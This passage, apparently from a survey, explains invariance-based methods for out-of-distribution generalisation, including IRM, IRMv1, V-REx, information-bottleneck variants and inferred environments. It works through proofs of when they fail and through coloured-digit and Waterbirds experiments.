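| Colour | 0.390 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Whole image | 0.489 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

Colour and shape both have a marginal penalty of zero, but colour is more informative, so it scores better than shape under the adversarial objective at every value of $\gamma$. The whole image has a small penalty because shape and colour agree slightly more often in one environment than in the other. Once $\gamma$ exceeds about 48, colour alone scores better than the whole image, so the best of these candidates is an encoder that discards shape, the stable feature, and keeps colour, the shortcut.

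AFLAC doesn't help here. The labels are equally common in both training environments, so $p(E\mid Y)$ equals $p(E)$ and AFLAC's target becomes full marginal invariance. A discriminator that also receives the label can detect the problem, because colour matches the label more often in one environment than in the other. If we penalise $I(Z;E\mid Y)$ instead of $I(Z;E)$, shape scores better than the whole image once the penalty weight exceeds about 21.

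A penalty on $I(Y;E\mid Z)$, the violation of predictive invariance, also detects colour. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) notes that the adversarial objective, $I(Z;Y)-\lambda I(Z;E)$, fails when label frequencies change, and replaces the second term with $\lambda I(Y;E\mid Z)$. For the disease marker at the two hospitals, the old penalty is 0.147 bits and the new one is zero.

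### Which invariance suits which causes

Each of the three conditions suits a different causal structure, and a theorem by Wang and Veitch explains why. They consider a hidden nuisance factor that is associated with the label but doesn't cause it, such as the room lighting in the retinal photographs. Ideally, a feature would keep the same value if the lighting had been different. We can't check this directly because nobody recorded the lighting or repeated each photograph under different lighting.

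Wang and Veitch assume that the nuisance factor and the label share a hidden cause, and that environments differ only in the distribution of that cause. They prove that three families of causal structure fit this description. In each family, a feature that does not depend on the nuisance factor must satisfy a particular condition, which the learner can test with environment labels.

| Causal structure | Example | Condition that follows | Does one readout stay best in every environment? |
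|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Retinal photographs | Class-conditional invariance | Only if label frequencies stay the same |
| The stable features cause the label, and others may be its effects | Blood tests and body mass as predictors of disease | Predictive invariance | Yes |
| A hidden factor influences both the nuisance factor and the label directly | Helpfulness of product reviews | Marginal invariance | Not in general |

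Every feature that does not depend on the nuisance factor satisfies the condition, but features that do depend on it may also satisfy the condition, just as colour satisfies marginal invariance.

The last column matters because an invariant representation is only useful if a readout trained on it still works in a new environment. When the label causes the features, the error rate within each class stays the same there, and only the mix of classes changes. If a model misses 20% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, its overall error is 15% at a hospital where half are sick and 11% where a tenth are. Wang and Veitch expect these changes in class mix to be limited in practice. But for product reviews, the hidden factor affects the label directly, so the best prediction from the same features can differ arbitrarily between books and electronics. Marginal matching is the right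 condition here, but it guarantees nothing about accuracy without further assumptions.

An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how matching the distribution of features across environments can fail when features cause the label. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. In both, the best least-squares prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself. But a weighted sum $aX_1+bX_2$ has variance $\sigma^2\big[(a+b)^2+b^2\big]+b^2$, which is the same in both environments only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so a linear encoder that matches the features perfectly has to discard both $X_1$ and $X_2$.

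Wang and Veitch also test the pairing on a two-cue version of the coloured digits, in which label frequencies differ across four training environments. The label causes the shape cue in one variant, and the shape cue causes the label in the other. They train models using invariant risk minimisation, with and without first reweighting the examples to make label frequencies equal.

When the label caused the shape cue, the unweighted method still used colour, and its printed outputs imply an accuracy of 42.5% in the test environment. The reweighted method followed shape and reached the optimum of 75%. When the shape cue caused the label, the unweighted method followed shape, but the reweighted one learned to output zero for every input, because reweighting had made the relation between shape and label differ across environments. Before reweighting, a shape cue of −1 indicates label −1 with probability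 0.75 in both environments. After reweighting, that probability is 0.56 in the environment where 90% of shape cues are −1, and 0.88 in the one where 10% are. Engineers often balance classes as a routine step, but in this experiment whether the method worked depended on it.

In most image benchmarks, the label causes the image, which should favour class-conditional invariance. Wang and Veitch cite *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, in which class-conditional methods consistently beat methods that match the overall distribution. Wang and Veitch offered this causal explanation after the results were known, so it is weaker support for the theorem than their two-cue experiment, where they could control the causal structure.

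Someone who knows the nuisance factor doesn't have to choose between the conditions. Wang and Veitch prove that training on versions of each image with every possible value of the nuisance factor, and requiring the same features for all of them, gives the best representation that ignores the factor, whatever the causal structure. For retinal photographs, this could mean varying the brightness. In practice, the list of transformations is never complete, and a transformation can accidentally change the label. For example, recolouring a photograph of a bird may make it look like a different species.

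## Requiring one prediction rule for all environments: the method and proofs of failure

When researchers cannot list or vary the nuisance factors, their main evidence about which features are stable is the record of which environment each example came from. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses this record to search directly for predictive invariance, meaning features for which the same readout is optimal in every training environment. IRM recovers the stable feature in several simple problems, but other researchers have since proved that it fails in only slightly more complicated ones.

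### The two-level problem

IRM chooses a representation $f$ and a readout $w$ by solving

$$\min_{f,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} R^e(w\circ f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\, R^e(\bar w\circ f)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Minimising the sum favours informative features, while the constraint favours predictive invariance. This correspondence is exact with log loss and an unrestricted readout. The best readout's loss in environment $e$ then equals the uncertainty that remains about the label once we know the features and the environment. Minimising the sum therefore maximises $I(Y;Z\mid E)$ (with equally weighted environments), and a shared best readout exists only if $I(Y;E\mid Z)=0$.

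In the coloured-digit task, the best readout from shape gives the indicated label a probability of 75% in both training environments, so shape satisfies the constraint. The best readout from colour gives 90% in one environment and 80% in the other, so colour violates it. The loss must depend on these probabilities. If it counted only errors, predicting the label indicated by colour would be the best rule in both environments, and the constraint would accept it.

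The regression example from the previous section shows the same thing when $Y$ is a number instead of a class. $X_1$ causes $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best coefficient for $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments. The best coefficient for $X_2$ alone changes from 0.952 to 0.976, and the best coefficients for the two together change from (0.09, 0.91) to (0.05, 0.95), so only $X_1$ has a shared readout. Minimising the highest error across environments would not single out $X_1$. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this kind of training amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training errors, and minimising any such average here gives $X_2$ a large coefficient.

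### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for any candidate $f$ requires a separate minimisation in each environment. Repeating these minimisations at every step of training a network takes too much computation, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty.

The slope of the loss with respect to the shared readout is a better penalty than the distance between the shared readout and the best readout in each environment. Suppose the representation contains $X_1$ and a scaled-down copy of the shortcut, $cX_2$. For any nonzero $c$, the best readout can undo the scaling with a coefficient that grows as $c$ shrinks. The distance penalty therefore grows as $c$ shrinks, then drops to zero when $c$ reaches zero, so gradient descent moves away from the solution at $c = 0$. The slope is zero at the best readout and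 changes smoothly with $c$.

One redundancy remains. Multiplying the features by ten and dividing the readout by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, so the readout can be any fixed nonzero value. Arjovsky and colleagues set it to the number 1 and let $f$ output the prediction itself (for classification, the log-odds). This gives the practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_f \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}\left[R^e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}\,R^e(w\cdot f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

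The penalty measures whether multiplying all the model's scores by the same factor would lower the loss in environment $e$. For a classifier, it detects scores that are overconfident or underconfident overall in that environment. It doesn't measure whether a more complicated adjustment would help.

A classifier that follows colour fits the pooled data best with 85% confidence. Its log-odds are then ±1.73, and the slope is $1.73\times(0.85-p)$, where $p$ is how often colour matches the label. The slope is −0.087 in the environment where colour matches 90% of the time and +0.087 where it matches 80% of the time, so the penalty, which is the sum of the squared slopes, is 0.015. A classifier that follows shape with 75% confidence has zero penalty, but its log loss summed over both environments is 1.12 nats, compared with 0.85 for colour. Shape therefore has the lower total only if $\lambda$ is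 above about 19. As with the information penalties in the earlier sections, the weight must be large because the two training environments differ so little.

Even for linear models, the set of solutions with zero penalty can have several separate pieces, one of which contains the useless solution that predicts zero for every input. The result of training therefore depends on the model's initial parameters.

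Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, in a linear model, invariance across the training environments implies invariance everywhere. The input must be a linear mixture of stable and unstable variables, and the environments must be diverse enough that none is redundant. For an input with $d$ coordinates and a linear representation of rank $r$, which keeps $r$ independent combinations of the coordinates, the theorem requires more than $d-r+d/r$ environments. With 100 coordinates, it requires more than 100 environments at rank 10 and more than 52 at rank 50. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic, since two or three environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a nonlinear version.

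### Equalising the losses instead

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, replace the gradient penalty with a simpler one. Their method, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_{e} R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big).$$

The sum again rewards informativeness. The variance penalises unequal losses across the $m$ training environments. Having equal losses is related to predictive invariance but isn't the same condition. For the colour classifier with 85% confidence, the losses are 0.336 and 0.509 nats, and their variance is 0.0075. This is exactly the average of the two squared slopes in IRMv1, so on this task the two penalties respond to colour in the same way.

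The name comes from a version of the method that extrapolates. Ordinary worst-case training covers mixtures of the training environments, with positive weights that add up to 1. Krueger and colleagues also allow negative weights. If we take 8 times the environment where colour's error is 20% and subtract 7 times the one where it is 10%, we get 90%, which is colour's error in the reversed test environment. Shape's error remains 25% under any weights. Even mild extrapolation, with weights beyond 1.5 and −0.5, makes colour's error higher than shape's. Reducing the differences in loss between environments can mean raising the loss in the easiest one, which ordinary training never does.

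Krueger and colleagues prove that exactly equal losses lead to the causal rule if the inputs include all the causes of the label, the environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and the label is equally noisy for every input. In the linear case, three different interventions on each input variable are enough, or 30 for ten variables. A wrong rule could have equal losses only if the interventions satisfied a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions, so a third intervention excludes it.

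V-REx requires equal noise across environments, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that it performs poorly otherwise. In the regression example, the causal prediction $\hat Y=X_1$ has squared errors of 10 and 20 because the label is noisier in the second environment. The prediction $\hat Y=X_2$ has an error of 1 in both, and it is the only linear rule with equal errors. V-REx with a large $\beta$ therefore selects this shortcut, and its error can grow without limit if something later disturbs $X_2$. IRMv1 handles the same example correctly because only $X_1$ and the zero prediction have a zero penalty in both environments.

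V-REx has an advantage over IRM when environments differ only in how often each input occurs. The full input then already satisfies predictive invariance, so IRM's constraint excludes nothing. V-REx still gives extra weight to the environment with the highest loss, which can help if a small network would otherwise fit inputs that are rare overall poorly.

### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies what IRM selects when it has unlimited data from each environment, and therefore no sampling error. The label is +1 or −1 with fixed probabilities. Stable features follow a Gaussian distribution whose centre depends on the label in the same way in every environment, while the centres and variances of $d_e$ environmental features change between environments. The model's input is a mixture of all these features.

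If the mixture is linear, the outcome depends on the number of training environments. With more than $d_e$ environments, except in degenerate cases, a linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero readout can't use any environmental feature. With $d_e$ or fewer, and linearly independent centres, some representation that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the stable features alone, so IRM's optimum relies on shortcuts.

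A small example with one stable feature and two environmental features shows why. The stable feature is centred at 1 for label +1 and at −1 for label −1. For label +1, the environmental features are centred at (2, 0) in one training environment and (0, 2) in the other, with the signs reversed for label −1. All the noise has variance 1, and both labels are equally common. Each environmental feature is unstable on its own, but their sum has the same distribution within each class in both environments. Suppose the environmental features in a new environment are centred at (−2, 0) for label +1.

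| Features used | Satisfies IRM's constraint in training? | Error in both training environments | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | yes | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum of the environmental features | yes | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Stable feature and the sum | yes | 4.2% | 71.8% |

IRM selects the last row because it has the lowest training loss. The middle row illustrates another theorem, that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and still have a lower training loss than one using the stable features. V-REx would also accept all three rows, because each row's loss is equal across the training environments, and so would a method that matches features within each class. The sum has a variation of 0 in training and 0.84 once we include the new environment, so no expansion function can bound the increase.

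Each training environment imposes one equation on the weights of the environmental features, and each feature supplies one adjustable weight. A third training environment with centres at (2, 2) would solve the problem, because the sum would be twice as far from zero there as in the other two, and no other combination would be the same in all three. But a photograph may vary in hundreds of ways unrelated to the label, and the picture collections in the previous sections have three training environments at a time. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that having enough environments is perhaps unlikely.

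#### A network that is invariant only near the training data

With nonlinear representations, reaching a certain number of training environments no longer guarantees that the method works. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the centre of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its data. They then construct a predictor that uses only the stable features inside these balls. Outside them, it is the ordinary ERM classifier, which uses all the features.

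In many dimensions, the points of a Gaussian distribution lie at nearly the same distance from its centre, so a ball slightly larger than this distance misses almost none of them. With 1,000 environmental features and balls about 22% wider than the typical distance, the theorem implies that the predictor departs from the stable rule on fewer than one training example in a trillion. Its IRMv1 penalty is correspondingly tiny. On a new environment whose centres are far enough from all the training ones, almost every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor matches ERM. If the relation between environmental features and label has also reversed strongly enough, its error exceeds about 97.5%. (This last part assumes that the pooled ERM classifier works reasonably well in each training environment.)

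Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem proves that a bad predictor exists and comes very close to the optimum of the penalised objective, but not that training a network would find it. This is weaker than their conclusion that IRM fundamentally doesn't improve on ERM in this setting. Gradient descent seems unlikely to produce a predictor that switches rules at the edge of the data, though networks may well do something less extreme. The theorem does rule out a guarantee for distant environments based on the objective alone. Any such guarantee also needs an assumption about how the network extends its behaviour beyond the training data.

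### What the practical penalty misses

The failures above affect the exact two-level problem as well as IRMv1. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a separate failure caused by IRMv1's simplification of that problem. They reduce the coloured-digit task to two cues, shape and colour, each with a value of +1 or −1, and train with squared error. On the original task, IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ finds the same solution as exact IRM, but the failure appears when shape is the stronger cue.

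Suppose shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. In the test environment, colour disagrees 90% of the time. The predictions in the table are for images whose shape indicates +1, and the opposite images get the opposite predictions. The losses are half the squared error.

| Method | Prediction if colour also indicates +1 | Prediction if colour indicates −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
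|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, even though its penalty is exactly zero. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.946 when both cues indicate +1, so IRMv1's prediction of 0.956 is slightly too high. When the cues disagree, the average label is 0.385, so its prediction of 0.294 is too low. Multiplying all the predictions by a factor above 1 would improve the second group and worsen the first, and the two effects cancel. The penalty measures only the effect of such a common factor, so it is zero despite the errors. A readout that could adjust the two predictions separately would change them differently in each environment.

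Adding more environments of this kind doesn't expose the problem, because the effects cancel however reliable colour is, even when its relationship with the label is reversed. This predictor therefore has zero penalty in all of them. It also has a lower training loss than exact IRM's solution as long as colour disagrees with the label less than about 28% of the time on average. Increasing $\lambda$ moves the solution steadily from ERM's towards this predictor.

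The practical damage in this example is limited to the confidence of the predictions. All three trained predictors follow shape when choosing a label, so each errs 10% of the time in every environment. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on coloured images with these flip rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the networks did not reproduce the full disadvantage the theory predicts.

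Sampling noise causes a more general problem, because two finite samples almost never have exactly the same relation between features and label, even if the populations do. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which IRM learns the right rule and shifted the flip rates slightly, for example from 25% and 10% to 24.5% and 10.5%. After that, only the constant zero predictor satisfied the constraint exactly. On any fixed dataset, a large enough $\lambda$ will therefore probably push the model towards a constant, which fits the collapse to 50% accuracy in the public reimplementation from the first section. $\lambda$ must be large enough to stop the model from using colour but small enough to allow for differences due to noise, and there is no established way to set it without data from the test environment.

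### Conditions under which exact IRM works

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result for the two-level problem. They split the input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and consider every environment in which the label has the same distribution given $X_1$. Nothing else has to stay the same, so $X_2$ can be related to the label in any way at all. They need no linear model, no Gaussian distributions and no particular causal graph. For squared error, the solution of IRM has the lowest possible worst-case risk over all these environments if four conditions hold:

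- Every continuous representation that satisfies predictive invariance across the training environments also satisfies it across all environments.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of $X_1$.
- The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$, so that it can keep everything in $X_1$.
- The probability density of the label given $X_1$ changes continuously.

For classification with log loss, the last condition changes: at every value of $X_1$, at least two labels must remain possible.

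The theorem depends mainly on its opening condition, which excludes the example with two environmental features whose sum was invariant only in training. Toyota and Fukumizu don't say which training environments would satisfy this condition in their general setting, and they list this as an open problem. They also assume that the two-level problem can be solved completely, so the theorem doesn't cover IRMv1.

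Kamath and colleagues prove that invariance in the training environments can carry over to other environments under certain conditions. They assume that a few numbers, such as the reliability of colour, describe each environment, and that the probabilities are an analytic function of these numbers. The values of an analytic function, such as a polynomial, in a small region determine its values everywhere. If the inputs and labels can take only finitely many values, almost any two distinct training environments are then enough for exact invariance to carry over. If the function is only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. For the weaker form of invariance behind IRMv1, their proof requires a continuous range of environments.

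A predictor that remains invariant in new environments may still have a higher error there than in training. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two features that are each predictively invariant on their own, but that no invariant predictor can combine. A predictor based on the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The loss of a predictor based on the second ranges from 0.455 to 0.50, because that feature takes an uninformative value more often in some environments. If the training environments all come from the low end of this range, IRM selects the second predictor, although the first has the lower worst-case loss. This is consistent with Toyota and Fukumizu's result, because their family of environments is so large that every invariant representation is a function of $X_1$. The family in this example is smaller, so a competing feature can also be invariant.

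### When stable features already determine the label

The condition that at least two labels must remain possible excludes most photographs. A picture of a cow shows a cow whatever the background, and the people who label such pictures rarely disagree. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is why IRM often fails on ordinary classification tasks.

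Ahuja and colleagues call stable features fully informative if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once we know them, and partly informative otherwise. In the original coloured-digit task, shape is only partly informative. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, and colour copies the label after the flip, so colour adds information about the label. If colour instead copied the digit's true class, shape would be fully informative. They report that IRM beats ERM by a wide margin on the original task but does no better than ERM on a version where shape is fully informative.

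The two properties explain the difference. If shape contains all the information the image has about the label, and its relation to the label never changes, then the distribution of the label given the whole image is also the same in every environment. The whole image therefore satisfies predictive invariance and is as informative as any representation can be, so neither property gives a reason to discard colour.

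Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with two binary features. A stable feature $x_1$ always equals the label, and a shortcut $x_2$ usually does, with a reliability that varies between environments. A classifier that predicts 1 when $2x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1.5 is right about all four possible inputs, which have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its error is zero in every training environment, however many there are, so it is optimal in all of them and satisfies IRM's constraint for error rates. But in a new environment the shortcut might take values outside the training range, as a colour might if a new camera makes it much stronger. If $x_2$ is −1 for examples with label 1 and 2 for examples with label 0, their scores are 1 and 2 respectively, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

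A classifier that uses only $x_1$ would have been safe. To select it, the objective must favour representations that contain less information. The information bottleneck, an older idea from information theory, does this by penalising the information a representation carries while rewarding what it reveals about the label. If the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time, the score $2x_1+x_2$ has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while $x_1$ alone has 1 bit. Both predict the label perfectly in training, so a compression term favours $x_1$, the stable feature.

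Invariance is still needed when compression is used. In the original coloured-digit task, shape and colour each have an entropy of 1 bit, and colour is more informative, so a compression term alone would keep colour. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, combining invariance with compression works whether the stable features are fully or partly informative. The combination still can't separate two features that both match the label perfectly in training and are equally simple.

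Ahuja and colleagues also prove that, in linear classification, no algorithm can guarantee good predictions if the stable features may take values that never occurred in training, because many boundaries can separate the same two groups of training points. In linear regression, the stable features may take new values in a new environment, because a line fitted on one range of values continues in only one way outside it. For photographs, the classification result would mean that a detector trained only on adult cows is not guaranteed to recognise calves, whatever it learned about backgrounds.

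### Well-separated classes with the wrong meaning

The wording of an invariance condition can also sound right while the condition constrains the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues, whose Waterbirds experiment appeared in the first section, study maximal coding rate reduction, an objective that some researchers use to build networks whose layers are easier to interpret. It rewards features that spread out over the whole dataset but stay compact within each class:

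$$J=\tfrac12\log\det(I+aM)-\tfrac12\sum_y p_y\log\det(I+aM_y).$$

Here $M$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over all feature vectors $z$, $M_y$ is the same average within class $y$, $p_y$ is the share of examples in that class, and $a$ sets the precision of the coding. Each log-determinant roughly measures the volume the features fill.

In their model with two binary features, the feature that always equals the label has the highest possible score, which is 0.511 with $a=8$ and natural logarithms. A shortcut that disagrees with the label 1% of the time scores 0.477. If the correlation then reverses and the shortcut disagrees 99% of the time, its score is still 0.477, but the error of a classifier already trained on it rises from 1% to 99%. The formula measures only how well the features separate the classes, and swapping the two classes doesn't affect that.

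Zhou and colleagues then add a condition, modelled on IRM, that one linear transformation of the features must give the highest coding score in every training environment. The shortcut satisfies this exactly, however much its reliability varies, because the best transformations are always those that place its two values at right angles. The near-total failure described in the first section therefore remains possible, even with a score arbitrarily close to the optimum. A shortcut that was right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another would violate IRM's own constraint, since the best predicted probabilities would differ. It would still satisfy the coding version, which requires only that the same way of arranging the features be best in every environment, regardless of which arrangement goes with which label.

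These theorems concern nearly optimal representations. But if all four inputs occur in training, every exact optimum of the coding objective in this model supports perfect predictions in the new environment. Zhou and colleagues also prove that if the label frequencies stay the same and the features of each class shift by at most $\rho$ in total variation, the error of any fixed classifier changes by at most $\rho$. For the reversed shortcut, $\rho$ is 0.98, so class-conditional invariance is violated almost as strongly as possible.

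Their experiment on Waterbirds used the original coding objective without the added invariance condition. They trained a ResNet-18 network from scratch and tested it on birds whose background didn't match their type. The network scored 10.90% on waterbirds on land (642 images) and 57.07% on landbirds on water (2,255 images), or 46.84% across both groups. It answered "landbird" for 57% of the landbirds on water but for 89% of the waterbirds on land, so it probably relied on the background and also tended to answer "landbird" in general. Maps of which pixels affected the output also showed more sensitivity to the background than to much of the bird, but Zhou and colleagues include maps for only one training image per class.

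### Environments that nobody recorded

All these methods require a record of which environment each example came from, which many datasets lack. Creager and colleagues proposed a way to construct environments from the pooled data. They train an ordinary ERM model, keep it fixed, and divide the training examples into groups to maximise IRM's gradient penalty for this model. They then train a new model to be invariant across these groups.

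An example's contribution to the slope in IRMv1 is negative if the fixed model classifies it correctly and positive if it doesn't, so the division mostly separates correctly classified examples from misclassified ones. In the coloured-digit task, ERM follows colour, so one group contains the images whose colour matches the label and the other contains the rest. Shape still matches the label 75% of the time in both groups, because the colour errors are independent of the label noise. These constructed environments are better than the recorded ones because colour's reliability differs by 100 percentage points from one environment to the other, instead of 10.

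The same procedure assumes that the ERM model relies on a shortcut, so it can do harm when ERM has already found the stable feature. In the example from Kamath and colleagues, shape matches the label 90% of the time and ERM follows it. The procedure then puts the images whose shape matches the label in one group and the rest in another. Shape now looks completely unstable, while colour matches the label 77.5% of the time in both groups. Invariant training on these groups would discard shape and keep colour, and accuracy in the reversed test environment would fall from 90% to 10%.

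Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Consider two pairs of equally large environments, where the errors of shape and colour are independent given the label:

| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 75% and 75% | 90% and 80% | Shape |
| Second pair | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% | Colour |

Once we pool the two environments in each pair, the two datasets have the same distribution: shape is right 75% of the time, colour is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any method given only the pooled examples must therefore treat both cases alike, and it will choose the wrong feature in at least one of them. The procedure of Creager and colleagues would keep shape in both, because ERM relies on colour in both. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases. That requires other information, such as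 the date of each image, the camera that took it, or knowledge of how colour came to be related to the label.

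## Controlled experiments that vary the strength of invariance

The proofs about IRM concern ideal solutions, but in practice someone has to choose a penalty weight and train a network with it. To find out what the weight does, researchers plant a known shortcut in the data and train the same model many times, changing only the weight. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference between the trained models must come from the penalty. The experiments also show how much invariance removes the shortcut, and how much removes useful features as well. But the experimenter decides how strong the shortcut is and how much it varies between environments, so the results don't show how often data from real hospitals or cameras resemble the experimental data.

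### The coloured digits and a weight of 91,257

In 2019, the researchers who proposed IRM tested it on the coloured digits, with ten runs per method.

| Model | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal use of shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy fell by only 4 points between the training and test environments, while ERM's fell by 70. IRM's predictions still weren't fully invariant. Among images with the most extreme scores, the share with label 1 differed between environments. The researchers suspected there were too few such images to estimate the difference well.

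IRM achieved this result with a surprisingly large penalty weight of about 91,257, applied only after the first 190 training steps. *DivIL* (2025) lists these settings, which came from a random search over 50 trials. In the idealised calculation for IRMv1, a weight of about 19 was enough for shape to beat colour. That calculation assumed unlimited data, whereas each training environment here has 25,000 images, and by chance shape matches the label slightly more often in one environment than in the other. At a weight of 91,257, this chance difference adds about 0.4 nats on average to the objective of a classifier that follows shape, bringing its total to about 0.97 nats per environment. A classifier that predicts 50% for every image has a lower, and therefore better, total of 0.69. IRM's success therefore probably depended on what the network had learned before the penalty reached full strength,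 and perhaps on when training stopped.

The choice of settings also relied on the test environment. The V-REx paper reused IRM's settings, reached 68.7%, and acknowledged that such results come from tuning on the test set. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) tried weights from 10 to 100,000 and kept the model that did best on validation images with the test environment's reversed colours. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) did the same and added that even the ranges of settings came from looking at test performance, which is hard to avoid on this task.

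Without this help, IRM's advantage is hard to obtain. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 with a weight of a million had a much lower test loss than ERM on the original task. But the model that performed best in the training environments did notably worse at test time than predicting zero for every image. DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks, includes the coloured digits and holds out each of the three environments in turn. When researchers chose the settings using only images from the training environments, ERM averaged 52.0% accuracy, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%.

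*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) examined the training process of nine methods, including IRMv1 and V-REx. From a random initialisation, all nine failed at all five penalty weights, even though the researchers chose the penalty weight and stopping point using test accuracy. IRMv1 reached 54.0% and V-REx 53.1%. Training with ERM first raised these figures to 68.9% and 69.3%, but accuracy varied erratically with the length of the ERM phase, and too long a phase could lower accuracy by more than 20%.

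Zhang and colleagues then started six of the methods from a network that had learned only shape, and applied the largest penalty weight in their range. Accuracy still fell because training moved the networks back towards relying on colour. They think the penalties are too strong to optimise reliably, yet too weak to enforce the intended invariance.

Memorisation may explain part of this drift. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that the squared slope that IRMv1 penalises is at most $2L\delta$ in any training environment, where $\delta$ is the total training loss and $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change when the readout is rescaled. A large network can bring its training loss close to zero by memorising the images. If $L$ is moderate, the penalty is then close to zero too, whichever features the network uses,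 and a larger penalty weight only multiplies a very small number.

Zhang and colleagues propose giving the network a variety of features before applying any penalty. They train one model, then another that must do well both on the images the first got right and on those it got wrong, and finally a single network that reproduces the outputs of both. When training started from this network, IRMv1 and V-REx scored between 66.5% and 70.3%, not far below the 72.1% of a network trained on shape alone. It seems that these penalties can select among features a network already has, but are bad at getting it to learn new ones.

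### A threshold for each feature

The coloured-digit experiments combine the difficulties of finding the right features, getting training to converge, and choosing the settings. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, avoid most of these by studying a model small enough that they can calculate how each penalty strength affects each feature.

The prediction from a feature $X$ is $w\theta X$. The weight $w$ determines how strongly the feature enters the representation, and $\theta$ is the readout's weight. Their product $\beta=w\theta$ is the feature's loading, which measures how much the prediction depends on it. Training minimises

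$$-a\,w\theta+\frac{m}{2}(w\theta)^2+\frac{\mu}{2}(w^2+\theta^2)+\frac{\lambda\gamma}{2}w^2.$$

Apart from a constant, the first two terms are half the mean squared error. Here $m=\mathbb{E}[X^2]$, and the task signal $a=\mathbb{E}[XY]$ measures how well the feature predicts the label. The third term is weight decay with strength $\mu$, a standard way to keep weights small. The last term is the invariance penalty with strength $\lambda$, where the feature's environmental sensitivity $\gamma$ measures how much the feature changes between environments.

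Whether the model uses a feature at all depends on what happens when both weights are close to zero. The term with $(w\theta)^2$ is then negligible, and the best readout weight for a given $w$ is $\theta=aw/\mu$. Substituting this leaves

$$\tfrac12\Big(\mu+\lambda\gamma-\frac{a^2}{\mu}\Big)w^2.$$

If the bracket is negative, increasing $w$ from zero lowers the objective, so the model picks up the feature. If it is positive, $w$ shrinks back to zero. The feature therefore vanishes once the penalty strength reaches

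$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}.$$

For example, let $\mu=0.1$. A shortcut with a strong task signal, $a=0.8$, and a sensitivity of $\gamma=1$ vanishes at $\lambda=6.3$. A stable feature with a weaker signal, $a=0.5$, and a sensitivity of $\gamma=0.1$ vanishes at $\lambda=24$. Any penalty strength between 6.3 and 24 therefore keeps only the stable feature. If the shortcut's sensitivity is 0.2 instead, it vanishes at $\lambda=31.5$, and no strength removes it while keeping the stable feature.

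When $\mu$ is small, the order depends almost entirely on $a^2/\gamma$, the squared task signal relative to the sensitivity. In the first case, this ratio is 0.64 for the shortcut and 2.5 for the stable feature. In the second, it is 3.2 for the shortcut, so the shortcut outlasts the stable feature. The hardest shortcuts to remove are therefore those that predict the label very well and change little between the training environments.

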